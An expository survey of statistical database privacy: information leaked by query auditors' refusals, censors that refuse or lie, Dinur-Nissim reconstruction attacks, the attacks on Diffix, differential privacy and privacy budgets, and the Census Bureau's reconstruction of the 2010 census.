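When values are yes or no, whether a query is harmful can depend on its answer. A count of three yeses among three patients reveals every patient's value, but a count of two doesn't reveal any one patient's value. To withhold only the harmful answers, an auditor has to check the true answer before it decides. Its decision then depends on the secret data, and the questioner can see whether it refused.

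*Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2014), which grew out of a 2005 conference paper, showed that this can defeat the auditor. Suppose a database holds three numbers, and the auditor has revealed that their sum is 15. A questioner then asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses.

The largest number must be at least 5, since the average is 5. If it were higher, say 8, the auditor could safely give that answer, because any of the three people might have the 8. Only a maximum of exactly 5 would disclose anyone's number, because all three numbers would then have to be 5. The questioner can therefore work out all three values from the refusal, even though the auditor refused in order to protect them.

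A refusal can also expose someone the refused query did not cover. In another example from Shmatikov's slides, every value lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor must stop anyone from narrowing a value to a range one unit wide. It refuses to give the sum of the first two values. A questioner who knows the rule can infer that both are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100, since any other sum would leave more uncertainty. An auditor that ignores its earlier refusal would then answer that the second and third values sum to 50, because that sum looks safe by itself. The second value therefore cannot be 99 or more, so the first two are between 0 and 1, and the third is between 49 and 50.

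Running an offline check before each answer is therefore not enough to make an online auditor safe, because the check covers what the released answers reveal but not what the questioner learns from the refusals.

### Auditors whose refusals reveal nothing

Kenthapadi and colleagues' solution is the simulatable auditor. It decides whether to answer from three things only: the past queries, the past answers and the new query. It does not use the new query's true answer or any other secret data. If the past queries are $q_1,\ldots,q_t$ and their answers are $a_1,\ldots,a_t$, the decision on the next query has the form

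$$D(q_1,\ldots,q_t,\;a_1,\ldots,a_t,\;q_{t+1}).$$

The questioner already has everything in the brackets, so anyone who knows the procedure could run it and predict a refusal before sending the query. The refusal provides no new information, because every database that fits the past answers would produce the same refusal.

To be safe, the auditor considers every answer that the new query could have, given the history, and refuses if any of them would disclose a protected value. After releasing the sum of three numbers as 15, it must refuse to give their maximum, because a maximum of 5 would reveal that all three are 5. It must refuse even if the numbers are 3, 4 and 8 and the answer would be harmless.

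The matrix test for totals of unrestricted numbers is already simulatable, because it depends only on which records each query includes. *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* found that an auditor of such totals in a large database would not have to refuse very often.

Kenthapadi and colleagues showed that a simulatable auditor can handle maximum queries, but it has to refuse some that would be harmless to answer. Suppose the auditor has said that the highest of three salaries is $90,000, and somebody asks for the highest of the first two. If that were lower, the third person would have to earn $90,000. The auditor must decide without looking at the new answer, so it has to refuse even if one of the first two people earns $90,000 and the answer would not reveal anyone's salary.

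If the data are yes-or-no values, a simulatable auditor that forbids every exact disclosure must refuse every query for a total, even the first, because the answer might show that everyone in the group is a yes. A useful auditor needs a different definition of disclosure.

Kenthapadi and colleagues proposed a definition of privacy based on probability. The auditor must keep the chance that a protected value lies in a given small interval close to what it was before any queries. The researchers showed that sums can be audited simulatably under this definition. The definition covers partial disclosures that an exact test would miss, but the auditor must start by assuming how likely the different values are.

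*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead describes an auditor that calculates what each refusal reveals and includes that information when it checks the next query. This would prevent the disclosure of the third value in the interval example. In the sum-of-15 example, though, calculating the leak after the refusal would be too late, so such an auditor also has to check what a refusal would reveal before refusing.

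### Refusing and lying to protect known secrets

Controlled query evaluation applies auditing to statements instead of totals. An administrator lists the statements that a user must not learn, and a program called the censor checks each answer against a log of what the user already knows. In 1983, Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet studied censors that refuse to answer, and Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian later proposed censors that give false answers. AIhub's *Enhancing controlled query evaluation through epistemic policies* (2024) describes an extension with richer rules about what to protect.

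Biskup and Weibert's *Refusal in Incomplete Databases* uses a database of job applicants' illnesses as an example. The statement "this applicant has cancer" is a potential secret, meaning it needs protection only if it is true. The censor may therefore reveal that a healthy applicant does not have cancer. It keeps the secret if there is always another possible database that would have given the same answers and in which the applicant does not have cancer.

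#### What refusal needs

A censor that refused to answer only when the applicant had cancer would fail in the same way as the auditor of the maximum. Biskup and Weibert assume that the user knows the list of secrets and the censor's procedure, so the user would infer from a refusal that the applicant has cancer. If the database always contains the answer, the censor must therefore refuse whether or not the applicant has cancer. The forum post *Glomarization FAQ* makes the same point about someone who truthfully denies every crime they did not commit but refuses to answer about one, and so effectively confesses to it.

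Many databases have gaps, so the true answer to a query may also be "unknown", which gives the censor more options. *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert, 2005) describes a censor that must hide only a "yes". It refuses when the answer is "yes" or "unknown", but still says "no" when the answer is "no". A user who receives a refusal cannot tell whether the applicant has cancer or the database has no information. A truthful "unknown" is not always safe, because the user may be able to infer something from the missing information.

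Refusal also works only if the log is correct. The censor cannot protect a secret that the user could already infer before the first query, and it protects only the statements on the list. Suppose the list contains "has AIDS" and "has cancer", and the user knows that the applicant has AIDS, cancer or influenza. The user asks about influenza, and the censor truthfully answers no, because that confirms neither secret. It then refuses all questions about AIDS and cancer. The user now knows that the applicant has at least one of the two, though not which, and that may be enough for the applicant to be denied the job.

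An administrator who wants to prevent this has to add "has AIDS or cancer" to the list. Pappachan's *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* sets a much stricter standard called full deniability, under which the answers must not let a user infer anything about the sensitive data.

#### What lying needs

A censor that lies can say that an applicant with cancer does not have it. The user gets the same answer for a healthy applicant, so the answer reveals nothing, even to a user who knows the procedure. That user would also know to disregard the answer, so the lie deceives only people who do not know what the censor protects.

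Lying fails when every answer would reveal a secret. In the example above, once the user knows that the applicant does not have influenza, "yes" to the cancer question reveals cancer and "no" points to AIDS. Biskup and Weibert call this a hopeless situation. The censor can avoid it by protecting "has AIDS or cancer" from the start. It then has to answer the first question falsely, saying that the applicant has influenza, and can safely deny the cancer afterward. The censor must therefore plan for combinations of secrets and keep its later answers consistent with its earlier lies.

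A censor can also combine the two methods, lying when only the true answer would be harmful and refusing only when every answer would be. In the example, it truthfully says that the applicant does not have influenza and then refuses the cancer question. The censor needs no extra refusals to make this one safe, because it would refuse whatever the true answer was.

#### Choosing between them

Refusing to answer is better than lying if people will act on the answers. Biskup and Weibert mention military applications and hospitals, where doctors and nurses need reliable information to choose the right medication. But when the system refuses, the user notices at once that it is withholding something. Lying can hide this, but honest users may then rely on false statements without warning.

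The choice also depends on what the user knows about the policy. *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation* (Biskup and Bonatti) compares refusal, lying and the combination according to whether the user knows the policy and whether it protects potential secrets or "secrecies". A secrecy is a statement whose truth or falsity must stay hidden, whichever holds. *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying* (Biskup, 2000) found that when users do not know which statements are secrecies, refusal can protect the same secrets as lying while giving more useful answers. If users know the policy, a censor that refuses has to withhold more, because they can work out the reason for each refusal.

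## Reconstruction from noisy answers, and differential privacy

A database can answer every query a little inaccurately instead of refusing dangerous ones. Denning's random samples did this, but her experiments did not establish how much noise would protect the data from a questioner who could keep asking. Dinur and Nissim (2003) showed in *Revealing information while preserving privacy* that below a certain level of noise, a questioner can recover almost every secret in the database, whatever method the program uses to produce the noise. This recovery of the underlying records from published statistics is called reconstruction.

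### How much noise is too little

In Dinur and Nissim's model, the database holds one secret bit for each of $n$ people, such as 1 for someone who has a disease and 0 for someone who does not. A questioner chooses a subset of the people and asks how many of them have a 1. The program returns a number within $E$ of the true count.

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of the attack in which the questioner selects people by facts already known, such as age or occupation, instead of by name. This works as long as those facts distinguish everyone.

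Dinur and Nissim's first theorem applies to an attacker who asks about every possible subset of the $n$ people in a database, which takes $2^n$ queries. If every answer is within $E$ of the truth, the attacker can recover all but at most $4E$ of the bits. With 1,000 people and answers within 50 of the truth, the attacker gets at least 800 people's bits right.

In the proof, the attacker goes through every possible database and picks any one whose counts are all within $E$ of the answers. At least one exists, because the true database fits. One of the queries covered exactly the people whom the chosen database marks as 0 but who are really 1. The true count for that query is the size of the group, while the chosen database gives a count of zero. Both counts are within $E$ of the same answer, so the group has at most $2E$ people. The same reasoning applies to people wrongly marked as 1, so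 the chosen database has at most $4E$ mistakes in all.

The error must be a fixed fraction of the database's size to defeat this attacker. Guessing each person's bit by tossing a coin would get about half of them right, and the theorem guarantees that the attacker does better than that until $E$ reaches $n/8$. For 1,000 people, that is an error of 125 in every count, which would make most statistics useless.

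The second theorem matters more in practice, because no real attacker can ask about every subset when a group of only 100 people has more than $10^{30}$ of them. An attacker who asks about a number of random subsets proportional to $n$ can, with high probability, recover all but at most a fixed multiple of $E^2$ of the bits. If $E$ is well below $\sqrt n$, $E^2$ is a small fraction of $n$, so the attacker recovers nearly all of them.

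The square root comes from the way random errors cancel. Suppose the attacker's guess is wrong about $d$ people. A random subset contains about half of them, and the wrong 1s partly offset the wrong 0s. As with coin tosses, they rarely cancel exactly, so the count from the guess typically differs from the true count by about $\sqrt d/2$ or more. The attacker keeps a guess only if this difference never exceeds $2E$, so after enough random queries $d$ cannot be much larger than $E^2$ for any remaining guess.

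| People in the database ($n$) | $\sqrt n$ | As a share of $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 308,745,538 (US population in 2010) | 17,571 | 0.006% |

An error of 1,000 hardly matters in a count of half a million people, so this much noise is acceptable in a large database's main totals, but it would make figures for a village of 300 meaningless. The table also shows that a fixed amount of noise protects people less as the database grows. An error of 10 is at the threshold for a database of 100 people but far below it for one of 10,000.

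### Solving for the secrets

Random queries reduce the number of questions, but checking all $2^n$ possible databases would still take far too long. The attacker avoids this search by allowing each person's value to be any number between 0 and 1, solving a linear program to find values that fit all the answers, and then rounding each value to 0 or 1.

Wrong answers can reveal exact values. For example, suppose Ann and Ben have a disease, Cal and Dee do not, and every answer may be off by 1.

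| People in the query | True count | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cal | 2 | 3 |
| Ann, Ben, Dee | 2 | 3 |
| Ann, Cal, Dee | 1 | 0 |
| Ben, Cal, Dee | 1 | 0 |

No single answer reveals anyone's value. But since the errors are at most 1, Ann, Ben and Cal must have a total of at least 2, and Ann, Cal and Dee a total of at most 1. Writing each person as an initial,

$$(a+b+c)-(a+c+d)=b-d\ge 2-1=1.$$

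Values cannot go above 1 or below 0, so Ben must have the disease and Dee must not. In the same way, comparing the first row with the fourth shows that Ann has it, and comparing the second with the third shows that Cal does not. The questioner learns all four values even though all four answers were wrong.

The errors happened to help the attacker here. If each had gone the other way, the answers would have been 1, 1, 2 and 2, which exactly fit the opposite database, where Cal and Dee are the patients. An attacker guards against this by asking many more questions, so that a badly wrong database is very unlikely to fit all the answers.

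A later version of the attack, by Dwork, McSherry and Talwar, works efficiently even if a quarter of the answers are wildly wrong. It chooses the values that minimize the total error.

### Attacks on a commercial system

*Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (Cohen and Nissim, 2018) used this later version against Diffix, a program sold by the start-up Aircloak. Diffix sits between an analyst and a confidential database and answers an unlimited number of queries, adding a little noise to the answers. Aircloak advertised it as compliant with the European Union's data protection law and said that the French data protection authority had evaluated it favourably.

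*When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2019) explains how Diffix produced its noise. For each condition in a query, Diffix added two random numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1. It derived one from the wording of the condition, and the other from both the wording and the identities of everyone in the query set. A count of 37-year-old men in one postcode has three conditions and so six random numbers, which gives a typical error of $\sqrt6$, or about 2.4. Repeating a query produced the same noise, so a questioner could not average it away. Diffix also suppressed counts below a threshold of about four people.

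Adding noise for each condition was a sensible defence against Dinur and Nissim's attack. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains that an attacker who individually listed half of the $n$ people in a database would need about $n/2$ conditions, and the noise would grow to roughly $\sqrt n$. Cohen and Nissim needed to select an arbitrary half of the people with a single condition. They had Diffix apply a formula to each client's identification number and use one digit of the result to determine whether to include the client. By changing the constants in the formula, they obtained 3,500 subsets random enough for the attack.

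The attackers wanted to know which of the 827 real loans in a Czech bank's table had status "C". They started with a range of client numbers that contained 73 loans. Diffix added noise with a standard deviation of 4, about half of $\sqrt{73}$. The linear program correctly classified every loan in this range and in three others, which contained 110, 130 and 142 loans.

The perfect scores come from a reanalysis. In the original test, a slightly different program got only 75 per cent right in the last range, because calculations on large client numbers needed more precision than Diffix seemed to support. Dropping the affected queries raised accuracy to 100 per cent. In simulations with 100 people and the same noise, average accuracy passed 95 per cent at 1,150 queries and 99 per cent at 2,050.

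The attackers knew every client number in advance, which the rules of Aircloak's public bug bounty allowed. That is a lot of prior knowledge, but Cohen and Nissim showed in a simulation that an attacker might get it from the system itself. Given 100 possible client numbers, their program found 11 of the 12 in use, with no false positives.

Aircloak verified the attack, then banned mathematical functions on columns that identify individuals. In its second bounty programme, in 2020, Dick, Joseph and Schutzman circumvented the ban using the pick-up latitudes in a table of taxi records. Diffix did not classify latitude as identifying because many rows shared a value of zero. They limited their queries to a part of the table where every latitude was different, and recovered how passengers had paid with more than 95 per cent accuracy. Aircloak then also banned arithmetic inside rounding functions.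 The documentation of a later version, *Diffix Elm* (2022), still describes a form of the attack that works only if the identifiers are random text and the attacker knows all of them.

#### Noise that reveals who is in the group

Gadotti and colleagues exploited the noise. Suppose an attacker knows five facts that single out Bob and wants to know whether a bank rejected his credit application. The attacker asks how many rejected applicants match four of the facts, then asks again, excluding anyone who matches the fifth. Only Bob could be in the first group but not the second.

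If the bank accepted Bob, the two groups are identical. Most of the noise is then the same in both answers and cancels when the attacker subtracts one from the other, leaving a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the bank rejected him, the groups differ by one person, and Diffix draws new values for all the noise that depends on the group. The standard deviation rises to about 3.5. A large difference between the answers therefore suggests that the bank rejected Bob. Gadotti and colleagues repeated the test, varying which fact they left out. On four datasets, they were right 64 to 69 per cent of the time for people whom the known facts identified uniquely, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

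Their second attack was much more accurate. It added redundant conditions, such as "age is not 15" in a query about people aged 23, which changed the noise without changing the group. Across these variations, the difference between the two answers stayed almost the same if Bob was absent and varied much more if he was present. The attack correctly inferred the secret for 87 to 97 per cent of all the people it tried across the four datasets. A version with fewer queries, at most 32 per person, was correct for 91.7 per cent of the people it targeted, but could target only 55.4 per cent of people. Gadotti and colleagues ran these tests on their own implementation of the published design, not on a live Diffix installation.

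A week after Gadotti and colleagues published the first attack, Aircloak replied that it was impractical because real datasets rarely met its assumptions. They answered with the second attack, which checks its assumptions before guessing. Aircloak then proposed removing conditions that had little effect on the query set. Gadotti and Rocher, in slides for *When the Signal is in the Noise*, objected that this left the main weakness in place and might add another. If Diffix always deletes "age is not 15", for instance, the analyst learns that nobody in the database is 15. A refusal can reveal information in the same way if the auditor looks at the true answer before deciding whether to refuse.

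Each of Aircloak's repairs made a known attack harder to express in Diffix's query language, but the conditions of Dinur and Nissim's theorem still held because Diffix was still meant to answer unlimited questions with little noise. Any new way to select random-looking groups could therefore make reconstruction possible again.

### A promise about one person's data

Noise above $\sqrt n$ stops the efficient attack but does not make a database private. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* gives the example of a program that discards a random half of the records and answers queries from the rest. No attacker can reconstruct the discarded records, but the answers may expose everyone whose record was kept.

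An attacker may also just want to know whether somebody is in the database, which is sensitive if the database covers patients with one disease. In 2008, Homer and colleagues showed that published frequencies of genetic variants could reveal this to anyone who had that person's DNA. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust restricted access to such figures as a result. Dwork, Smith and colleagues later found in *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts* that adding noise may not prevent the attack, even if the attacker has just one other person's DNA for comparison.

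A defence designed against a list of known attacks may not stop an attack that isn't on the list. Moran, Nissim and Tsfadia (2025), in *Data Reconstruction*, suggest that even reconstruction may have no single definition that covers every case. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one person's data can affect what a program releases. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in 2006 in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*.

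Let $M$ be a program that uses some randomness to produce its output. It is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two databases $S$ and $S'$ that differ only in one person's data, and any set $R$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(S)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(S')\in R].$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) measures the privacy loss. If it is 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. If it is 1, the limit is 2.72.

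The definition also limits what an attacker can learn, whatever the attacker already knows. Suppose the attacker has every other record and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Ann has a disease. After seeing an output with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the attacker can be at most 52.5 per cent sure. With $\varepsilon=1$ the limit is 73 per cent, and with $\varepsilon=5$ it is 99.3 per cent, which is hardly any protection.

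#### Adding noise to a count

The Laplace mechanism is the standard way to meet this definition for a single number. It adds a random amount $z$, positive or negative, from the Laplace distribution, whose probability density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero:

$$p(z)=\frac{1}{2b}e^{-|z|/b}.$$

The scale $b$ is also the average size of the error. Changing one person's data can change a count by at most 1, so the program sets $b=1/\varepsilon$.

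Suppose a clinic has 40 patients with a disease and uses $\varepsilon=0.5$, so that $b=2$. The published figure will be within 6 of the true count about 95 per cent of the time, and the noise would be the same size if there were 40,000 patients. If the published figure is 43, the probability density there is 0.056 for a true count of 40, and 0.034 for a true count of 39, which is what it would be if Ann did not have the disease. The ratio is 1.65, or $e^{0.5}$, the most the definition allows. A reader can't tell from the figure whether Ann is a patient, but does learn that the clinic has roughly 40 of them.

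For a total, the noise depends on how much one person could contribute, which Dwork and her co-authors call the sensitivity. If nobody in the payroll example can earn more than $10,000 a month, a total with $\varepsilon=0.5$ needs noise with a scale of $20,000. Subtracting April's total from March's then gives the leaver's pay of $5,300 with an average error of $30,000. This much noise also makes the totals useless for a department of twelve, but it would barely affect the total for a company with 10,000 employees.

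Unlike Diffix, the Laplace mechanism chooses its noise without using the identities of the people in the query set, so the noise does not reveal who they are. It also draws new noise for every query, even a repeated one. A questioner can average the errors away by repeating a query, so the system has to count queries to prevent this.

### Spending a privacy budget

Privacy losses add up. If a program answers one query with a loss of $\varepsilon_1$ and another with $\varepsilon_2$, using separate noise, one person's data can change the probability of a given pair of answers by at most

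$$e^{\varepsilon_1}\times e^{\varepsilon_2}=e^{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}.$$

This property is called composition. It holds for any number of queries, including when the questioner chooses each one after seeing the earlier answers.

For example, a questioner might ask for the same count 100 times with $\varepsilon=0.1$ each time. A single answer has a typical error of about 14, but the average of the 100 has a typical error of only 1.4. By then the total loss is 10, which allows one person's data to change the probabilities by a factor of 22,000, so the protection has gone.

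A data holder can therefore set a privacy budget, the largest total loss it will allow, and stop answering when the queries have used it up. With a budget of $B$, the program answers the next query only if

$$\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\cdots+\varepsilon_t+\varepsilon_{t+1}\le B.$$

An auditor has to decide whether the next answer would be harmful in combination with the earlier ones. A program with a privacy budget only has to check how much of the budget has been used, so the only history it has to keep is a running sum. It doesn't need to recognise a tracker or work out the purpose of a query. If the amount of budget each query uses doesn't depend on the secret data, the program's refusals reveal nothing about that data, like those of a simulatable auditor.

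The budget also shows how much accuracy honest users lose. A budget of 1 allows ten counts with an average error of 10 each, or a hundred counts with an average error of 100 each. Simply adding up the privacy loss from each query overstates the noise needed when there are many queries. If the definition allows a tiny extra probability $\delta$ on top of the $e^\varepsilon$ factor, answering $n$ queries takes noise of only about $\sqrt n$, close to the level at which Dinur and Nissim's efficient attack stops working. Dwork, Smith and colleagues, in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, conclude from such comparisons that differential privacy reduces accuracy no more than is needed to stop the attacks they survey.

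Once the budget runs out, the data holder must either stop answering or accept a larger privacy loss. Dinur and Nissim's first theorem implies that some such limit is unavoidable, because no release can be both private and accurate for every question somebody might later ask. Composition does not determine how large the budget should be or how to share it among analysts. Abowd (2018), in *Staring-Down the Database Reconstruction Theorem*, treats the total as a policy choice that weighs accuracy against privacy. He was then chief scientist at the US Census Bureau, which planned to use differential privacy for the 2020 census. Among the method's disadvantages, he listed the need to count every use of the data against the budget.

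### What the guarantee does not cover

Differential privacy still allows people to learn facts about a population. Suppose a study that includes Bob finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer that knows Bob smokes might then raise his premium. Dwork, Smith and their co-authors do not count this harm as a breach of privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without Bob's data.

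A conclusion drawn from noisy statistics can be almost as specific as a personal record. If a factory has 200 workers and a differentially private count shows that about 198 of them have a lung disease, anyone who knows that Bob works there can infer that he is probably ill. Bob still counts as protected under the definition, because removing his record would change the count by at most one.

The guarantee also weakens for groups. Changing the data of $k$ people can change the probabilities by a factor of up to $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so with $\varepsilon=0.5$ a family of six gets the protection one person would have at $\varepsilon=3$. This is intentional, since a program that concealed the influence of every large group could not publish useful statistics. Differential privacy is therefore the wrong tool when the secret is itself a total. If an intelligence agency wanted to hide the size of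 its staff, a differentially private count of the entries in its telephone book would conceal whether any one employee was listed but reveal the size of the staff to within a few people.

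## The reconstruction of the 2010 United States census

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, nearly 500 for each person it counted. Anyone could download the tables for free, so an attacker didn't need a tracker or a cleverly worded query. Dinur and Nissim's theorems implied that so many accurate counts might expose the individual records behind them, and the Bureau's researchers tested whether they did.

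### Suppression, coarsening and swapping

Before 2020, the Bureau relied mainly on cell suppression, coarsening and record swapping to meet its legal duty of confidentiality.

Cell suppression means leaving small counts out of a table. Suppose an agency publishes counts of people by age on three streets and hides any count below 3.

| Street | Under 18 | 18 to 64 | 65 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
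| North | 6 | 14 | hidden | 21 |
| South | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| West | 7 | 9 | 6 | 22 |
| Total | 18 | 34 | 15 | 67 |

The hidden count is $21-6-14=1$, so the agency has to hide other cells to protect it, which statisticians call complementary suppression. If it hides the youngest and oldest groups on both North and South streets, the original count could be anything from 0 to 7. Each value determines the other three hidden counts, so eight tables fit the published figures. This protects the person on North Street until another publication rules out some of those tables.

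Suppression can remove most of the data published for small areas. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023), the Bureau's researchers and their collaborators applied suppression rules adapted from the 1980 census to the 2010 tables that states use to draw voting districts. The rules would have removed up to 87.7 per cent of the tables for census blocks, the smallest areas the Bureau reports on, even without complementary suppression. Mapmakers build districts of nearly equal population out of blocks, so they cannot work with so many tables missing. The loss of small-area data under suppression was one of the main reasons the Bureau adopted swapping for the 1990 census.

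Coarsening means publishing less detail, for example by grouping ages. Its weakness is that two coarse tables can be more precise together than either is alone. In 2010, one block-level table grouped ages into 23 bands and another gave single years of age for young people, so a reader who combined them had 38 bands.

Swapping exchanges the locations of some households before the Bureau makes any tables. A reader who finds a single Asian family in a block's table can't be sure that it lives there, because its record may have been swapped in from elsewhere. In 2010 the Bureau kept each block's total population and number of adults unchanged, which limited the possible swaps. After swapping, 96.4 per cent of records still matched the original responses on block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity, compared with 74 per cent in blocks with fewer than ten people.

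The Census Bureau considered the swapped file too sensitive to publish. The Bureau's public sample contained a tenth of the records and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. Yet the Bureau used the same file to publish tables for blocks with a single resident, because it assumed that tables reveal less than records.

### Solving a block of seven people

Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale (2018), in *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data*, show why that assumption fails, using a fictional block with seven residents. The agency in their example hides statistics about fewer than three people and publishes these:

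| Group | Count | Median age | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7 | 30 | 38 |
| Female | 4 | 30 | 33.5 |
| Male | 3 | 30 | 44 |
| Black | 4 | 51 | 48.5 |
| White | 3 | 24 | 24 |
| Married | 4 | 51 | 54 |
| Black and female | 3 | 36 | 36.7 |

A reader can solve this block by hand. Multiplying a group's mean age by its count gives the group's total age. The four Black residents have a total age of 194 and the three who are female have a total of 110, so the only Black male is 84. The four females have a total of 134, so the only white female is 24. The three males have a total of 132, which leaves 48 for the two white males. The median male age is 30, so the two white males must be 30 and 18.

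The middle Black female is 36, so the ages of the other two add up to 74. The median age of all four Black residents is 51, halfway between the two middle ages. One of those is 36, so the other is 66, which leaves 8 for the youngest female.

Only marital status remains to be worked out. The block's rules allow marriage from the age of 15, and the ages of the six residents who are old enough add up to 258. The ages of the four married residents add up to 216, which leaves 42 for the two single ones. They must be the residents aged 18 and 24, since no other pair has ages that add up to 42.

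Garfinkel and his co-authors gave the same constraints to a general-purpose solver, which found the answer in about two seconds on a 2013 laptop. A solver can also check whether any other set of residents fits the constraints. None does here, so a reader knows the reconstruction is correct without seeing the agency's records.

If the agency also hid the row for Black females, two solutions would fit. The second has residents aged 2, 12, 24, 30, 36, 72 and 90. An attacker can be sure of anything that is true in every solution. Both solutions include a white woman of 24 and a married man of 30, so hiding the row would not protect those two facts.

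### Reconstructing the whole country

Abowd and colleagues reconstructed five variables for every person in the 2010 census: block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not). They used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables, and those 34 contain about 5 billion statistics.

Some blocks can be reconstructed without a computer. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table gives this person's race as white, another gives the sex and age as male and 25 to 29, and a third shows that he was not Hispanic, so combining them gives a description that no single table contained.

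A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. The tables show that none was Hispanic, four were white and twelve were Black. They also break down each race by sex and age band, and show one white man aged 67 to 69. He is the only man on the block in that age band, so anyone who knows his age and address can use the tables to find the race and ethnicity recorded for him in the census.

For larger blocks, the researchers wrote each published count as a sum over unknown records and used software to find whole-number solutions. The block tables already gave the exact number of males and females in each of the 38 age bands. Race, ethnicity and exact age within a band remained uncertain.

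The researchers measured that uncertainty by calculating solution variability, the largest possible difference between any two sets of records that fit the tables. If it is zero, only one set fits and the reconstruction must be exact. An attacker can calculate it from public data alone.

Solution variability was zero in 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, which contained 97 million people. These blocks had an average of about 22 residents, compared with 114 in the rest. Nationally, at most 20.1 per cent of the reconstructed records could contain a wrong value, if an age counts as right when it falls in the correct band.

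These figures compare the reconstruction with the swapped file. 91.9 per cent of reconstructed records matched the original responses when ages were grouped into bands, but only 46.6 per cent matched with exact ages.

Adding tables made the attack stronger. An earlier version of the attack without two of the 34 tables had zero solution variability for 82.9 million people, so those two tables exposed another 14.3 million records to exact reconstruction. Both were ordinary counts of residents by race, and neither would have looked dangerous by itself.

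### Attaching names to the records

Reconstructed records have no names, so reidentifying people requires a second list that includes names, addresses, sexes and dates of birth. The researchers matched people on such a list to reconstructed records with the same block, sex and age, and copied race and ethnicity from those records. They then checked the results against each person's confidential census response.

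They tried two lists. One combined data that the Bureau had bought from four commercial suppliers around 2010. It was often out of date or wrong, and only 37 per cent of its usable records agreed with the census on a person's block, sex and age band. The other took these details directly from the census responses, to represent an attacker with excellent information.

| Attacker's list | People on it (millions) | Matched (millions) | Race and ethnicity correct (millions) | Share of matches correct |
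|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 286.7 | 166.1 | 68.5 | 41.2% |
| Census quality | 276.0 | 267.8 | 208.5 | 77.9% |

The totals are poor evidence of a privacy breach. An attacker who ignored the reconstruction and assigned everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would have been right for 45.9 per cent of the matches with the commercial list and 76.6 per cent with the better one. This guess was more accurate than the reconstruction with the first list and almost as accurate with the second.

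### Learning about a person or about a block

Critics had objected to earlier versions of the experiment on these grounds. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, compared it to a clinical trial without a control group. They simulated random guessing and concluded that chance would produce most of the Bureau's matches. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, guessed that each person was of their block's majority race and called the result a "non-attack", because the Bureau intends to let readers learn that majority.

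Abowd and colleagues accept that guessing does about as well overall, but in reply they consider what would happen if the Bureau left one person's record out. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7 per cent of people identified as white in 2020, so anyone can infer that a resident is probably white. As with the smoking study, this inference doesn't depend on the resident's own record.

In a block with nine white residents and one Asian resident, guessing "white" for everyone is right nine times out of ten but wrong about the Asian resident. If the Bureau removed her record, the tables would show only nine white people. An attacker who uses the tables to identify her race correctly must therefore be using her own census response.

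The researchers looked at about 3.4 million people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one on their block, who were the only people there of their sex and age band, and whose block had a provably exact reconstruction. With the census-quality list, the attack matched 2.4 million of them to a record and got the race and ethnicity right for 95.2 per cent of those. Guessing the block's majority race and ethnicity was right for 2.5 per cent, and guessing at random in proportion to the block's population was right for 20.2 per cent. With the commercial list, which covered 908,000 people in this group, the attack matched 587,000 and was right for 95.4 per cent of those.

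This is strong evidence that the tables exposed individual answers, though the group is only about 1 per cent of the population. Swapping also gave it some protection. The original responses would have matched all 3.4 million people, but nearly a million had no matching record in the swapped file. For those who did match, publishing the swapped records instead of tables would have allowed 95.6 per cent accuracy, so turning the records into tables gave these people almost no further protection.

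The problem extended beyond this group. In blocks with fewer than 100 residents, the researchers could examine 23.8 million people who differed from the majority. More than half of the attack's matches among them were correct, a rate at least 32.6 percentage points higher than that of the proportional guess.

### Is it a serious attack?

Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024), in *Escalation of Commitment*, argue that most of the reconstruction is just looking things up in tables. One Manhattan block had 50 women aged 22 to 24, of whom 44 were white and 43 were white and not Hispanic, so one white woman was Hispanic. The five Asian women were not Hispanic, because none of the block's Asian residents was. The age group had two Hispanic women, so the second must be the one remaining woman, whose race was "other". They say similar arithmetic works for over 90 per cent of the population.

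They infer that the Bureau probably knew about this in 2010 and judged the risk acceptable, which undermines its claim that better computers and algorithms had made the old methods unsafe. This reasonably challenges the Bureau's account of its decision, but it doesn't make the tables safer. Abowd and his co-authors reply that an attack is more worrying if more people can carry it out.

Muralidhar had earlier argued almost the opposite in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, which claims that there are a practically infinite number of possible reconstructions, each giving people different identities. Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the two arguments treat age. Exact ages are often impossible to determine, as the Bureau's 46.6 per cent figure confirms. When ages are grouped into bands, the solution-variability test proves that 97 million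 records have only one possible reconstruction.

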